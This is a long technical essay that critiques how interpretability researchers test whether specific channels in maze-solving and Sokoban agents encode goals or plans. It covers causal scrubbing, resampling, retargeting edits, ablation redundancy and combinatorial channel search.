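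In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers make a subjective judgement when they decide by hand whether a neuron is interpretable. They built on experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues in which each participant saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images also activated it strongly. A neuron counted as more interpretable the more often participants guessed correctly.

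These experiments cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that compares images. They scored each neuron by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. The program predicted human choices moderately well in the early layers of an image classifier, scoring up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. It did worse in later layers.

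This kind of score makes inspection repeatable, but it still measures how a neuron looks to people, not whether the rest of the network uses that neuron.

### Inspection in the Sokoban network

The Sokoban study is the best evidence that inspection can work. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The study's network has three convolutional layers with a memory, each with 32 channels that keep the layout of the board. Earlier researchers had already used probes to extract planned moves from the network, so Taufeeque and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for when they inspected all 96 channels and sorted them into groups.

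| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the researchers could make out | 21 |

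The researchers called the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels "path channels", 59 in all. To test the labels, they erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute their activations from the current board. This cut the solve rate, the share of levels the network completes, by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To check that the larger number of path channels did not explain the difference, they also did the same to a random 37 of the 59, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

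They then edited the channels to try to change the agent's next move, and tested this on 10,000 moves. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on trained probes. For agent movement, the rates were 53.2% for channel edits and 20.7% for probe edits. Agent-movement channel edits succeeded less often than box-movement ones because the agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included both kinds of move.

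Channels that people labelled by eye worked at least as well as the output of a trained probe. Their advantage is large for agent movement but small for box movement, given that each figure is uncertain by over two percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict the plan, including channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The researchers also used an automatic method to look for the same kinds of channel in four further, separately trained networks. For each channel, the method measured how well the activations predicted later moves, trying both signs and several offsets. It labelled a channel if the activations ranked a square where the move later happened above one where it did not in more than 95% of comparisons. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels agreed fairly well with the ones people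 had given. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed channels and false finds, was 73.7%. It found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each of the four further networks, which makes it unlikely that the researchers had imagined the pattern or that it was peculiar to one network. But the method could only find kinds of channel that people had already described.

The researchers describe the 21 unlabelled channels as "not very useful", but their measurements suggest that some carry information about the plan that inspection missed. When they predicted each channel's activations from the current positions of the agent, boxes and targets, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 15.5% for the unlabelled channels. Adding the future moves raised it to 40.3%, not far below the 48.0% for the labelled combined-path channels.

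The 10.5% drop for the non-path channels isn't negligible, and it probably understates how much the network depends on them. The experiment erased only what channels had stored from earlier moves, so it had little effect on channels that the network recomputes from the current board. For example, four of the next-action channels are in the non-path group, and editing them changed the agent's move as intended 99.7% of the time. In their notes, the researchers also call one entity channel very important because ablating it changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

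The study does not show that the eleven channels were well chosen, for two reasons. First, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled every channel and tested the ones that did not fit, whereas Grietzer and Turner kept only the channels that matched one description. Second, the reported success rates for edits cover the movement and next-action channels but not the entity channels, which mark where the targets are and are the closest counterparts of the cheese channels. The success rates therefore support inspection as a way to find a plan more than as a way to find a goal.

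### Making the selection more reliable

A numerical score for every channel would make the choice of cheese channels less dependent on what one or two people notice. Let $a_{kp}(c, m)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ when the cheese is at $c$ in maze $m$. One possible score is the share of the channel's variation that comes from the cheese's location alone:

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_p \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}_m[a_{kp}(c,m)]\big)}{\sum_p \mathrm{Var}_{c,m}\big(a_{kp}(c,m)\big)}$$

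To compute the numerator, we average the activation over many mazes for each cheese location, then take the variance of these averages across locations. The denominator is the total variance over mazes and locations. The score is 1 for a channel that depends only on the cheese location and 0 for one that doesn't depend on it. The mixed channel in the earlier table, $c + m/2$, scores 0.8.

The score treats bright, dark and displaced spots alike. But a channel like 121 would probably score low, because whether the path to the cheese leads up depends on the walls as well as the cheese's position. Separate scores for the direction to the cheese and for sums of channels would catch some of these channels.

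Plotting the scores of all 128 channels would also show whether the eleven form a natural group. If the eleven scored around 0.8 and the next channel scored 0.2, Grietzer and Turner would have found a real boundary. If the scores fell gradually, stopping at eleven would be as arbitrary as stopping at five or thirty.

Blind raters could check the visual judgement. Several people would look at the maps in random order, without knowing the channel numbers or any ablation results. Some maps would be decoys, with the cheese drawn in the wrong place. Two people who each picked eleven of the 128 channels at random would agree on about one on average, so agreement on nine or ten would be strong evidence that the pattern is there. This test would not cover channels in which nobody can see a pattern. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, note that measured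 effects tend to be larger when experimenters know which result to expect, so whoever judges the effect of an ablation from plots should be blind too.

The easiest precaution is to choose the channels on one set of mazes, tune the edits on another and measure the results on a third. Neuroscientists may need more scanner time to collect independent data, but a program can easily generate new mazes. Mini and colleagues held out mazes when they predicted the mouse's behaviour from distances in the maze. They fitted their model on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and confirmed their conclusions on another 10,000.

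## Testing whether the network uses the channels

Mini and colleagues tested whether the network uses the eleven channels by resampling their activations, an idea they took from causal scrubbing.

### How causal scrubbing works

Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors published the method in 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wanted a standard test because most researchers judged their explanations of networks case by case.

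One example in the post is a network that takes in three numbers and seems to check whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Suppose we think that one component, A, computes whether the first number is greater than 3. To test this, we would:

1. Run the network on an input such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Pick a random donor that matches this input on the feature A supposedly computes. The input (8, 0, 4) qualifies, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
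3. Copy A's activation on the donor into the forward pass on (5, 6, 7).
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the original.

If A depends only on whether the first number is greater than 3, the swap doesn't change the output. If A also depends on the second number, the output may change, because the donor has a 0 there instead of a 6.

The full method makes every swap that the hypothesis allows at the same time, working back from the output to the input. If the hypothesis leaves a component out altogether, its activation can come from any random input. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* puts the result on a scale:

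$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is an average error: $L_{\text{original}}$ for the unaltered network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ for the network after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ for the unaltered network with the correct answers shuffled. The score is 100% if the swaps leave the error unchanged and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling does. The researchers tested three claims about a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. One pair of claims scored 88%, another pair scored 84%, and all three together scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

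### Two predictions about the eleven channels

In symbols, Mini and colleagues' hypothesis is that the activations of the eleven channels, $z$, are a function of the cheese's position $c$ alone:

$$z(c, m) = g(c)$$

As before, $m$ is everything else in the image. If a donor maze has the cheese in the same place but different walls, $m'$, the hypothesis implies that $z(c, m') = g(c) = z(c, m)$. The channels should therefore be perfectly specific, so copying in the donor's activations should not change behaviour at any square of any maze.

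If the donor's cheese is at another position, $c'$, the copied activations are $g(c')$. Mini and colleagues expected the mouse to behave as if its own cheese were at $c'$. This doesn't follow from the hypothesis alone. In the unread copy described earlier, $z$ depends only on the cheese, yet swapping it never affects behaviour. The mouse's moves will change only if the later layers use the eleven channels, and for them to change as much as if the cheese had really moved, the channels must also be complete. If behaviour changes more when the donor's cheese is elsewhere than when it is in the same place, that is enough to support the claim that the network uses the channels.

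This test is simpler than full causal scrubbing. The hypothesis allows the other 117 channels to depend on anything, so the team left them unchanged. Donor mazes were also easy to get, because a program can generate a new maze with the cheese wherever the experimenter wants it. Ordinary data may contain no second input with the required feature, which Redwood Research lists as a limitation of causal scrubbing.

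### Moves at the decision square

Mini and colleagues resampled the eleven channels in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the donor maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

This gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the two figures as independent samples of 200 mazes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 37 points. The later layers therefore use something in these channels that depends on the cheese's position. But the mouse's preferred move also changed in about 22 of the 200 mazes (11%) when the donor's cheese was in the same place, although the prediction was zero.

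Some of those 22 changes may have been small. If the mouse goes up with probability 51% and right with probability 49%, a tiny shift changes which move is more likely. But a fall from 95% to 60% would not count as a change. Recording how far the probabilities moved at the decision square would distinguish small shifts from large ones.

The 40% also includes changes in any direction. Suppose the mouse preferred the path to the cheese and, after resampling, prefers the path to the top-right corner. It might be heading for the position of the donor's cheese, or it might have lost track of the real cheese and be going to the corner out of habit. The examples in the paper don't settle this, because the donors' cheese was always in the top-right or bottom-right corner. When it was at the top right, the mouse tended to go there, as it often does anyway. When it was at the bottom right, the mouse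 usually went to the top right instead. In both cases the channels affect behaviour, but the examples are weak evidence that the network reads a new destination from them, which retargeting tests better.

It is also hard to tell whether 40% is a lot, because actually moving the cheese would not change the preferred action in every maze. The new position might lie along the same path, or be so far away that the mouse ignores it. If moving the cheese changed the action in 45% of mazes, resampling the eleven channels would have nearly the same effect, but if it changed the action in 90%, resampling would have less than half the effect. Mini and colleagues do not report this rate, which researchers could measure with pairs of mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. *interpretability science*, a researcher's online essay, likewise argues that a single scrubbing score is hard to interpret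 without a reference value and some idea of how the scores are distributed.

### Probabilities across the whole maze

In another experiment, on 30 mazes, the team placed the mouse on every free square in turn and measured how much resampling changed its action probabilities. For each square they computed the total variation distance:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a) - \pi'(a)\right|$$

Here $\pi(a)$ and $\pi'(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ before and after resampling. If the probability of going up falls from 70% to 60% and the probability of going right rises from 30% to 40%, the distance is 10%. The team averaged this distance over all squares and mazes, then repeated the procedure with eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117.

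| Resampled channels | Donor's cheese in the same place | Donor's cheese at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven | 0.88% | 1.26% | 0.38 points |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% | −0.06 points |

The position of the donor's cheese added 0.38 points for the chosen eleven channels but made almost no difference for the random ones. This again suggests that the network uses the chosen channels' information about the cheese.

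This result supports specificity much less. For the eleven channels, the first figure should be zero, but it is 70% of the second. By simple subtraction, only 30% of the effect of resampling depends on where the donor's cheese was.

The 30% is a rough figure, because the two kinds of change may not simply add up. If they combine like independent random errors, their squares add instead, and the part due to the cheese is

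$$\sqrt{1.26^2 - 0.88^2} \approx 0.90$$

In that case the cheese's position matters about as much as everything else together. That is better for the hypothesis, but still far from what it predicts.

The averages also hide variation. In one maze from the online post, Mini and colleagues found changes of 0.2% with the cheese in the same place and 1.3% with it elsewhere, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but they noted that another resampling in that maze had given a higher number. One would need to know the spread over mazes and donors to judge how precise the averages are. As a rough indication, the two figures for the random channels differ by 0.06 points, probably by chance, and the figures for the eleven channels differ by about six times as much.

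### Does the authors' explanation work?

Turner thought these results were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. In the online post, Mini and colleagues suggested two reasons for this.

One was the selection bias mentioned earlier, towards channels with large effects on behaviour. As evidence, they compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they had picked at random. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and by 0.31% when it was elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06%.

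This could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but it can't explain why 0.88% is higher than zero. For small changes, the effect on the output $y$ is roughly the network's sensitivity to a channel multiplied by the change in the channel's activations:

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,\big(z(c, m') - z(c, m)\big)$$

If $z$ depends only on $c$, the term in brackets is zero, so the effect is zero however sensitive the network is. Greater sensitivity therefore matters only if the eleven channels also vary with the walls or the mouse, which the hypothesis rules out.

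They also said that the average might hide large shifts at a few central squares. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares. Resampling changes the probabilities by 0.6% at every square, and moving the donor's cheese adds a further 30% at just the two squares where the mouse chooses between the paths. Moving the cheese then raises the average change from 0.6% to 1.2%, so it accounts for only half of the average, but it accounts for almost all of the change at those two squares.

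This explains well why the two averages are so close, and it fits the clearer result at the decision square. As a remedy, one reader of the post proposed what amounts to weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it. But averaging can't explain the 0.88% either, because an average of zeros is zero. The 11% at the decision square also shows that the unwanted effect sometimes reaches the squares that matter.

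This explanation therefore supports a weaker hypothesis, that the eleven channels depend mainly on the cheese and partly on other things. Testing it would require a control group of channels with equally large effects. For each of the eleven, researchers could choose one of the other 117 that changes behaviour by about the same amount when resampled from random mazes. Together, the matched channels should also change the probabilities by about 1.26% when the donor maze's cheese is at a random location. If they carried no information about the cheese, they should change the probabilities by about as much when the cheese is in the same place, since the random channels' two figures were nearly equal. The chosen eleven's 0.88% would be low by comparison. Repeating this with many matched sets would show how often a set unrelated to the cheese gets as low as 0.88%.

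It would also help to know what else the eleven channels respond to. Because the filters are local, the cheese affects only nearby activations at this layer, and more distant ones can vary only with the walls and the mouse. In channel 55, most of the distant activations are negative, and Mini and colleagues suspected that they were "random garbage" with little effect on behaviour. After replacing these negative values with a constant, the researchers could still retarget the mouse about as well as before. The mouse seemed slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement also removed the peak there. Resampling only the activations near the cheese, and then only the distant ones, would show which group produces the 0.88%.

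The mouse's position may affect the result. According to the post, the team ran the donor maze once and reused its activations for every position of the mouse in the original maze. If any of the eleven channels respond to the mouse, the copied activations would usually encode the wrong position for it.

### Conflicts with the rest of the layer

Resampled activations are realistic on their own, but combined with the rest of the layer they may form a pattern unlike any that occurred in training. After a swap, the eleven channels may peak at the cheese's position in the donor maze while other channels still respond to its position in the original maze. No training maze contained two cheeses, and the donor position may be a wall in the original maze. The mouse's moves might then change because the later layers receive contradictory input, rather than because they use the eleven channels to locate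 the cheese.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges this difficulty. It says that the swapped inputs should stay "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of the correlations they have in training, but that it is unclear which correlations matter.

The number of donors affects how severe the conflict is. The online post describes copying the activations of all eleven channels from a single donor maze, whereas the procedure in Mini and colleagues' paper generates a new donor for each channel. All eleven channels peak at the same place if they share a donor, but they could peak at eleven different places if each has its own random donor. The 1.26% would then partly measure how the network reacts to channels that contradict each other. The appendix treats both designs as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses.

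### What a perfect result would show

If resampling with the cheese in the same place had changed nothing, that would be strong evidence that the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, at least on mazes like the ones tested. It wouldn't show that the channels encode the exact position. A channel that only distinguished cheese in the upper half of the image from cheese in the lower half would also pass this test, because that distinction depends only on $c$.

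Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, as Redwood Research points out. In these mazes, a detector for yellow patches would give the same results as a detector for cheese.

Some false hypotheses also pass because errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Someone wrongly hypothesises that the program ignores this number, and tests this by replacing the number with the last one from a random list. In a quarter of cases the swap lowers the answer by 2, which corrects the mistake. In another quarter it raises the answer by 2, so the error becomes 4. In the rest the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

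Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the absolute difference, at each square, between the mouse's probabilities before and after resampling, so a change at one square can't cancel a change at another.

In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls*, one of the developers of causal scrubbing suggested thinking of it as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so passing doesn't prove the hypothesis, but a failed prediction counts against it. Partial failure is harder to interpret. A few months after publishing the method, one of its developers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. The 0.88% poses the same problem, since nobody has established how far from zero the figure would have to be to make the label "cheese channel" misleading.

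### Changes in practice since 2023

Few researchers adopted the full method. In a later review of Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the method was moderately annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He had come to think that faithful explanations were feasible only for toy networks, and he recommended judging interpretability techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing on small models with reasonable success.

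*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations and did not share theoretical foundations. But researchers were also developing more formal tests. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, proposed a new way to measure how much a component matters to a model's performance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests of the claim that a small part of a language model performs a task. The tests check whether that part preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. In two of the six published examples examined, removing 20% of the connections had little effect.

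Controls also improved in work on game-playing agents. The Sokoban study, for example, compared groups with the same number of channels. But the channels in one group can still affect behaviour more strongly than those in another.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the theory into a mathematical framework for judging whether a simple explanation is faithful to a complicated network. Researchers in this area use interchange interventions, in which they swap activations in the network, make the corresponding change in the explanation, and check whether the two outputs still match. For the maze network, they would predict which way the mouse should turn if the cheese were where it is in the donor maze, and count a change at the decision square as a success only if the mouse turned that way. The 40% would then exclude cases where the mouse had only lost track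 of the real cheese, provided the donor's cheese was not on the path to the top-right corner.

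## Testing whether the set is complete

The resampling results show that the network uses the eleven channels, but it may also use information about the cheese in the other 117. If the eleven are the complete set, changing them alone should redirect the mouse as effectively as moving the cheese does. Mini and colleagues came close to this comparison in their retargeting experiments, but they set the channel values by hand instead of copying in natural ones.

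### The retargeting experiments

To measure how strongly the network steers the mouse towards a given square, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to it from the mouse's starting position and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along that path. They called this the normalized path probability:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

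Here $t$ is the number of steps, $s_i$ is the square the mouse is on after $i$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the move that keeps it on the path. Suppose a square is three moves away, and the moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The mouse follows the whole path with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The cube root of 0.216 is 0.6, so the square scores 0.6. A path of any length would get the same score if every move on it had probability 0.6. Without the root, distant squares would score low just because they take more moves to reach.

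This score is not a success rate. For example, if a ten-step path has nine corridor moves, each with probability 0.99, and one junction where the mouse takes the right turn with probability 0.1, the mouse follows the path only 9% of the time, but the square scores 0.79. The score also leaves out runs in which the mouse pauses or takes a wrong turn and still arrives.

The team used the first 100 mazes from the generator and removed the cheese from each. They then targeted each free square in turn, raised one activation near the matching position in each edited channel, and calculated the score.

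| Edited channels | Value in each | Sum of values | Average score, 13 by 13 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.647 |
| 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | 2.3 | 16.1 | between the other two |
| All eleven | 1.0 | 11.0 | 0.695 |

The difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over a path. If every move on a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the mouse would follow the path 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time, twice as often.

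For comparison, the team left the network unedited and placed real cheese at each target, which worked better than any of the edits. Real cheese is a suitable baseline because the network sometimes ignores it, so even a perfect imitation would not score 1. Mini and colleagues reasoned that if the eleven channels were the only route for information about the cheese, the edits would probably have worked as well as real cheese. They concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms, which would make the set incomplete. They show the advantage of real cheese in heatmaps but give no average, so it is hard to say how much is missing.

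### Other explanations for the shortfall

Since the layer's 128 channels together are complete, there are only two possible reasons why real cheese would influence the network's behaviour more than the edits do. The other 117 channels may carry information about the cheese that affects behaviour, which would make the set of eleven incomplete. Or the edits may poorly imitate what the eleven channels do when there is cheese, which would not by itself make the set incomplete.

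The edits are not natural. Channel 55 usually peaks at about 0.6, so the edited value of 5.5 is roughly nine times its usual peak. The edit to all eleven channels gives each the same value, although their natural peaks may differ. Each activation also covers about 2.4 maze squares, so an edit cannot always distinguish a target square from its neighbour. Real cheese could affect several neighbouring activations by different amounts, and later layers could use those differences to locate it more precisely.

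The team chose the sizes of the edits to make retargeting work as well as possible, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A size that works well in one maze may work badly in another, and eleven separately tuned sizes might have done better than one shared size. In that case, the channels matter more than the experiment suggests. But a large enough edit might also make a minor channel look important. Suppose the later layers add up a cheese signal of 0.6 from each of ten channels, for a total of 6. An edit of 6 to one channel would redirect the mouse as well as real cheese does, even though that channel normally supplies only a tenth of the signal. So even if the edits had matched the effect of real cheese, that wouldn't have proved the set was complete.

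Retargeting also becomes harder as the target gets further from the path to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the score falls from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Distance alone can't explain the shortfall, because the team placed the real cheese on the same squares, but it could magnify a small difference between the edit and real cheese. Near the path, a weak signal may be enough to draw the mouse aside, while further away only a strong one may overcome its tendency to go to the corner. An edit slightly weaker than real cheese could then do almost as well near the path and much worse elsewhere. The score for the unmodified network falls with distance too, so Mini and colleagues also divided the edited score by the unmodified one. The ratio stayed above 1, so the edit helped at every distance, though not always enough to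 change where the mouse went.

The shortfall is therefore moderate evidence that the set is incomplete. The evidence would be much stronger if the team had copied in the eleven channels' natural activations from the same maze with cheese at the target. Edit sizes and unnatural patterns could then no longer explain the shortfall, and any that remained would have to come from the other 117 channels.

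### The seven "effective" channels

Mini and colleagues called seven of the eleven channels "effective" and left out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99. They don't explain how they chose the seven, but the name suggests that they went by how well editing a channel steers the mouse. If so, choosing channels that visibly follow the cheese picked out four that are apparently poor at steering the mouse.

Channel 42 is unusual because editing it works only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output by tracking the network's sensitivity as the input changes gradually from a baseline. The results suggested to them that the rest of the network uses channel 42 very differently from channel 55. One idea raised in the discussion of their post is that channels such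 as 42 and 88 set off computations that each encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, channel 42 could be essential in a few situations and still score badly on an average over all squares.

The four omitted channels may also have needed a different edit, because they may mark places with negative or displaced values, as some of the Sokoban channels do. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze work, found that regions of strong negative activation marked places of interest to the agent. If a channel works like this, a positive value at the target's position is the wrong signal, and a failed edit is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the channel.

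Editing all eleven channels retargeted the mouse better than editing only the seven, even though the values added up to 11 instead of 16.1. The simplest explanation is that the other four channels helped. But 2.3 may have been a bad value for each of the seven, since the team reports tuning the value only for the other two edits.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A network may keep several copies of the same information, and one copy can mask another's effect in an experiment. Suppose two activations, $A$ and $B$, are both 1 when the cheese is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. In one network, the mouse goes right if either activation is 1. In another, it goes right only if both are 1. In both networks, it goes left otherwise.

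| Intervention | Either copy suffices | Both copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right, set $A$ to 0 | Mouse still goes right | Mouse goes left |
| Cheese on the left, copy in $A = 1$ | Mouse goes right | Mouse still goes left |

Ablating $A$ has no visible effect if either copy, $A$ or $B$, is enough on its own, and substituting $A$ has no visible effect if both are needed. In each network, one of the two experiments would lead us to think that $A$ is irrelevant, and the same experiments on $B$ would give the same results.

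Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a similar pair of circuits to explain why researchers should run both kinds of experiment. Spoiling an activation tests whether it is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while restoring one tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and neither result implies the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most methods for finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour rely on spoiling activations, and so cannot fully recover groups in which any one member is enough to produce the behaviour. A search for the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour can also miss members of such a group, because it needs only one.

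Completeness, as defined earlier, requires a candidate to pass in both directions. Suppose the candidate is $A$ in the network where either copy suffices. Moving the cheese from left to right for $A$ alone sends the mouse right, as moving it for the whole network would. But moving it from right to left for $A$ alone does nothing, because $B$ still signals that the cheese is on the right. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese before they edited the channels, so their retargeting scores cover only the first direction. The scores measure whether the eleven channels can create an attraction to a square, not whether the attraction to real cheese would survive without them.

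Grietzer tested the other direction by ablating channel 55, which only slightly weakened cheese-seeking. Removing the information from all 128 channels has a far larger effect. In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues subtracted the "cheese vector", the difference that the cheese makes to the whole layer when the mouse is at the start. The median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead, so the effect is specific to this vector. Adding the vector did almost nothing, perhaps because the signal was already strong enough. These results confirm that the layer as a whole carries what the mouse needs to find the cheese. They don't show how much of it is in the eleven channels, which one could investigate by subtracting only their part of the vector.

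### When each channel contributes a share

Real networks often add up many contributions, so no single copy is strictly necessary or sufficient. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a simplified network that sums the contributions of several components and decides by the sign of the total. Replacing a component's value with its value on another input changes the total by the difference between the two. Removing the component changes the total by that component's value on the current input. Either change can be larger.

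Suppose the mouse goes right if the sum of two activations is positive and left if it is negative. Each activation takes the usual values of channel 55, which are 0.6 when the cheese is on the right and −0.2 when it is on the left.

- With the cheese on the right, the sum is 1.2. Zeroing one activation leaves 0.6, so the mouse still goes right.
- With the cheese on the left, the sum is −0.4. Zeroing one activation leaves −0.2, so the mouse still goes left.
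- If we instead copy in 0.6 for one activation when the cheese is on the left, the sum becomes 0.4 and the mouse goes right.

The two activations contribute equally to controlling the mouse, but the swap makes each seem to control it alone, and the ablations make neither seem to matter. Khemais proves that such cases exist for any number of components from two upwards, so swapping one component at a time can overestimate its importance, and ablating one at a time can underestimate it.

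The same caution applies to channel 55's score of 0.647. It is 93% of the score for all eleven channels, but the edit was far larger than the channel's natural peak, so channel 55 doesn't necessarily carry 93% of their information.

Sufficiency also depends on where in the network we intervene. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component carries the word "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the later neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its normal value already includes the early component's contribution. Spoiling activations one at a time shows that the early component is also necessary. In the maze network, editing the "go up" channel in the last convolutional layer might send the mouse up without changing the eleven channels. The eleven could still be needed, since the later channel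 may depend on them when the cheese is really there.

A stricter test of sufficiency removes everything except the proposed parts. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this with a model of proteins, setting every component to zero except those in the hypothesis and checking whether the behaviour remained. In the maze network, zeroing the other 117 channels would probably remove information about the walls as well as any about the cheese. According to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for similar experiments, zeroing also puts a network in a state unlike those it normally enters. A fairer test would keep the information about the walls in those 117 channels and change only the information about where the cheese is.

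### Networks that compensate for damage

In the examples so far, the remaining copies carry on as before. In some language models, however, other parts change what they do after an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model completing the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Components called name movers supply the answer "Mary". When researchers ablate one, a backup component that doesn't normally supply the answer starts doing so.

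McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath's team found that backups made up for about 70% of what the ablated part had contributed. If a part normally adds 10 points to the correct answer's score, ablating it would then lower the score by only 3, so the part's effect would still be visible but it would look less than a third as important as it is. Khemais reports that Gong and colleagues more recently found in nine models that dormant backups distort estimates of importance.

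This may not carry over to the maze network. The eleven channels are in the same layer, so zeroing channel 55 there cannot change the other ten during that forward pass. Any active compensation has to happen in later layers. Grietzer's result also doesn't require active compensation, since Khemais's simplified network has no repair mechanism and shows the same pattern of weak effects from ablations and strong effects from swaps.

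Interactions of this kind also make it risky to add up the effects of separate ablations. Khemais tried 39 ablations on small language-style networks and compared the results with the predictions of the simplified model, in which removing one component leaves the others unchanged. The more the components interacted, the worse the predictions were, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations seemed to show a clear threshold below which the model worked, but the other 25 did not. If the maze network behaves similarly, the effects of ablating each of the eleven channels alone may not predict the effect of ablating them together.

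### Searching for a better set

Since tests of single channels can mislead, the obvious alternative is to test whole sets and keep the best. But there are too many sets to try. The number of ways to choose eleven channels from 128 is

$$\binom{128}{11} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{15}$$

Testing every set of eleven channels would take about 77 years at a million sets per second, and testing one set properly requires many mazes. There is also no reason to assume that eleven is the right number. There are $2^{128}$ sets of all sizes, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

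A greedy search takes much less computation. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the channel that improves the result most. To reach eleven channels, it tests 128 candidates, then 127, and so on down to 118, which makes 1,353 tests. However, it can fail on the network where both copies are needed. Neither copy improves the result alone, so the search may never add the first one and test the pair together.

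The search can also run in reverse, starting with all 128 channels and repeatedly removing the one that matters least. This version keeps both channels in a pair that has to work together, because removing either does damage. But if two channels carry the same information and either is enough, the search removes one without doing damage, and the other then becomes essential. The final set would work, but it would contain fewer channels than actually carry the information.

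Testing channels in pairs would catch the simplest of these cases and takes only 8,128 tests. Testing groups of three takes 341,376, which is still manageable for a network this small. But if the network spreads its representation of the cheese's location thinly over a hundred channels, no pair or group of three will have much effect, and the search will miss it.

Any such search also needs to penalise channels for carrying information about things other than the cheese. Otherwise it can always make the set more complete by adding channels, until the set includes all 128. If the missing information about the cheese is in channels that also encode the walls, each channel we add will make the set more complete but less specific, and there may be no set of whole channels that is both complete and specific.

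## Channels, directions and subspaces as rival units

The candidates tested so far have been sets of whole channels, but a weighted sum of channels can encode the cheese's location even when no single channel shows it.

We can treat the 128 activations at one position of the layer as the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space, with each channel as one axis. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of channels, and a subspace is the flat region that several directions span. A channel is therefore a special case of a direction, with weight 1 on that channel and 0 on the rest, and a set of channels is a special case of a subspace.

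### Why channels might be special

If the network only computed weighted sums, channels would be an arbitrary choice of axes. We could rotate the axes, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and get the same moves from the mouse.

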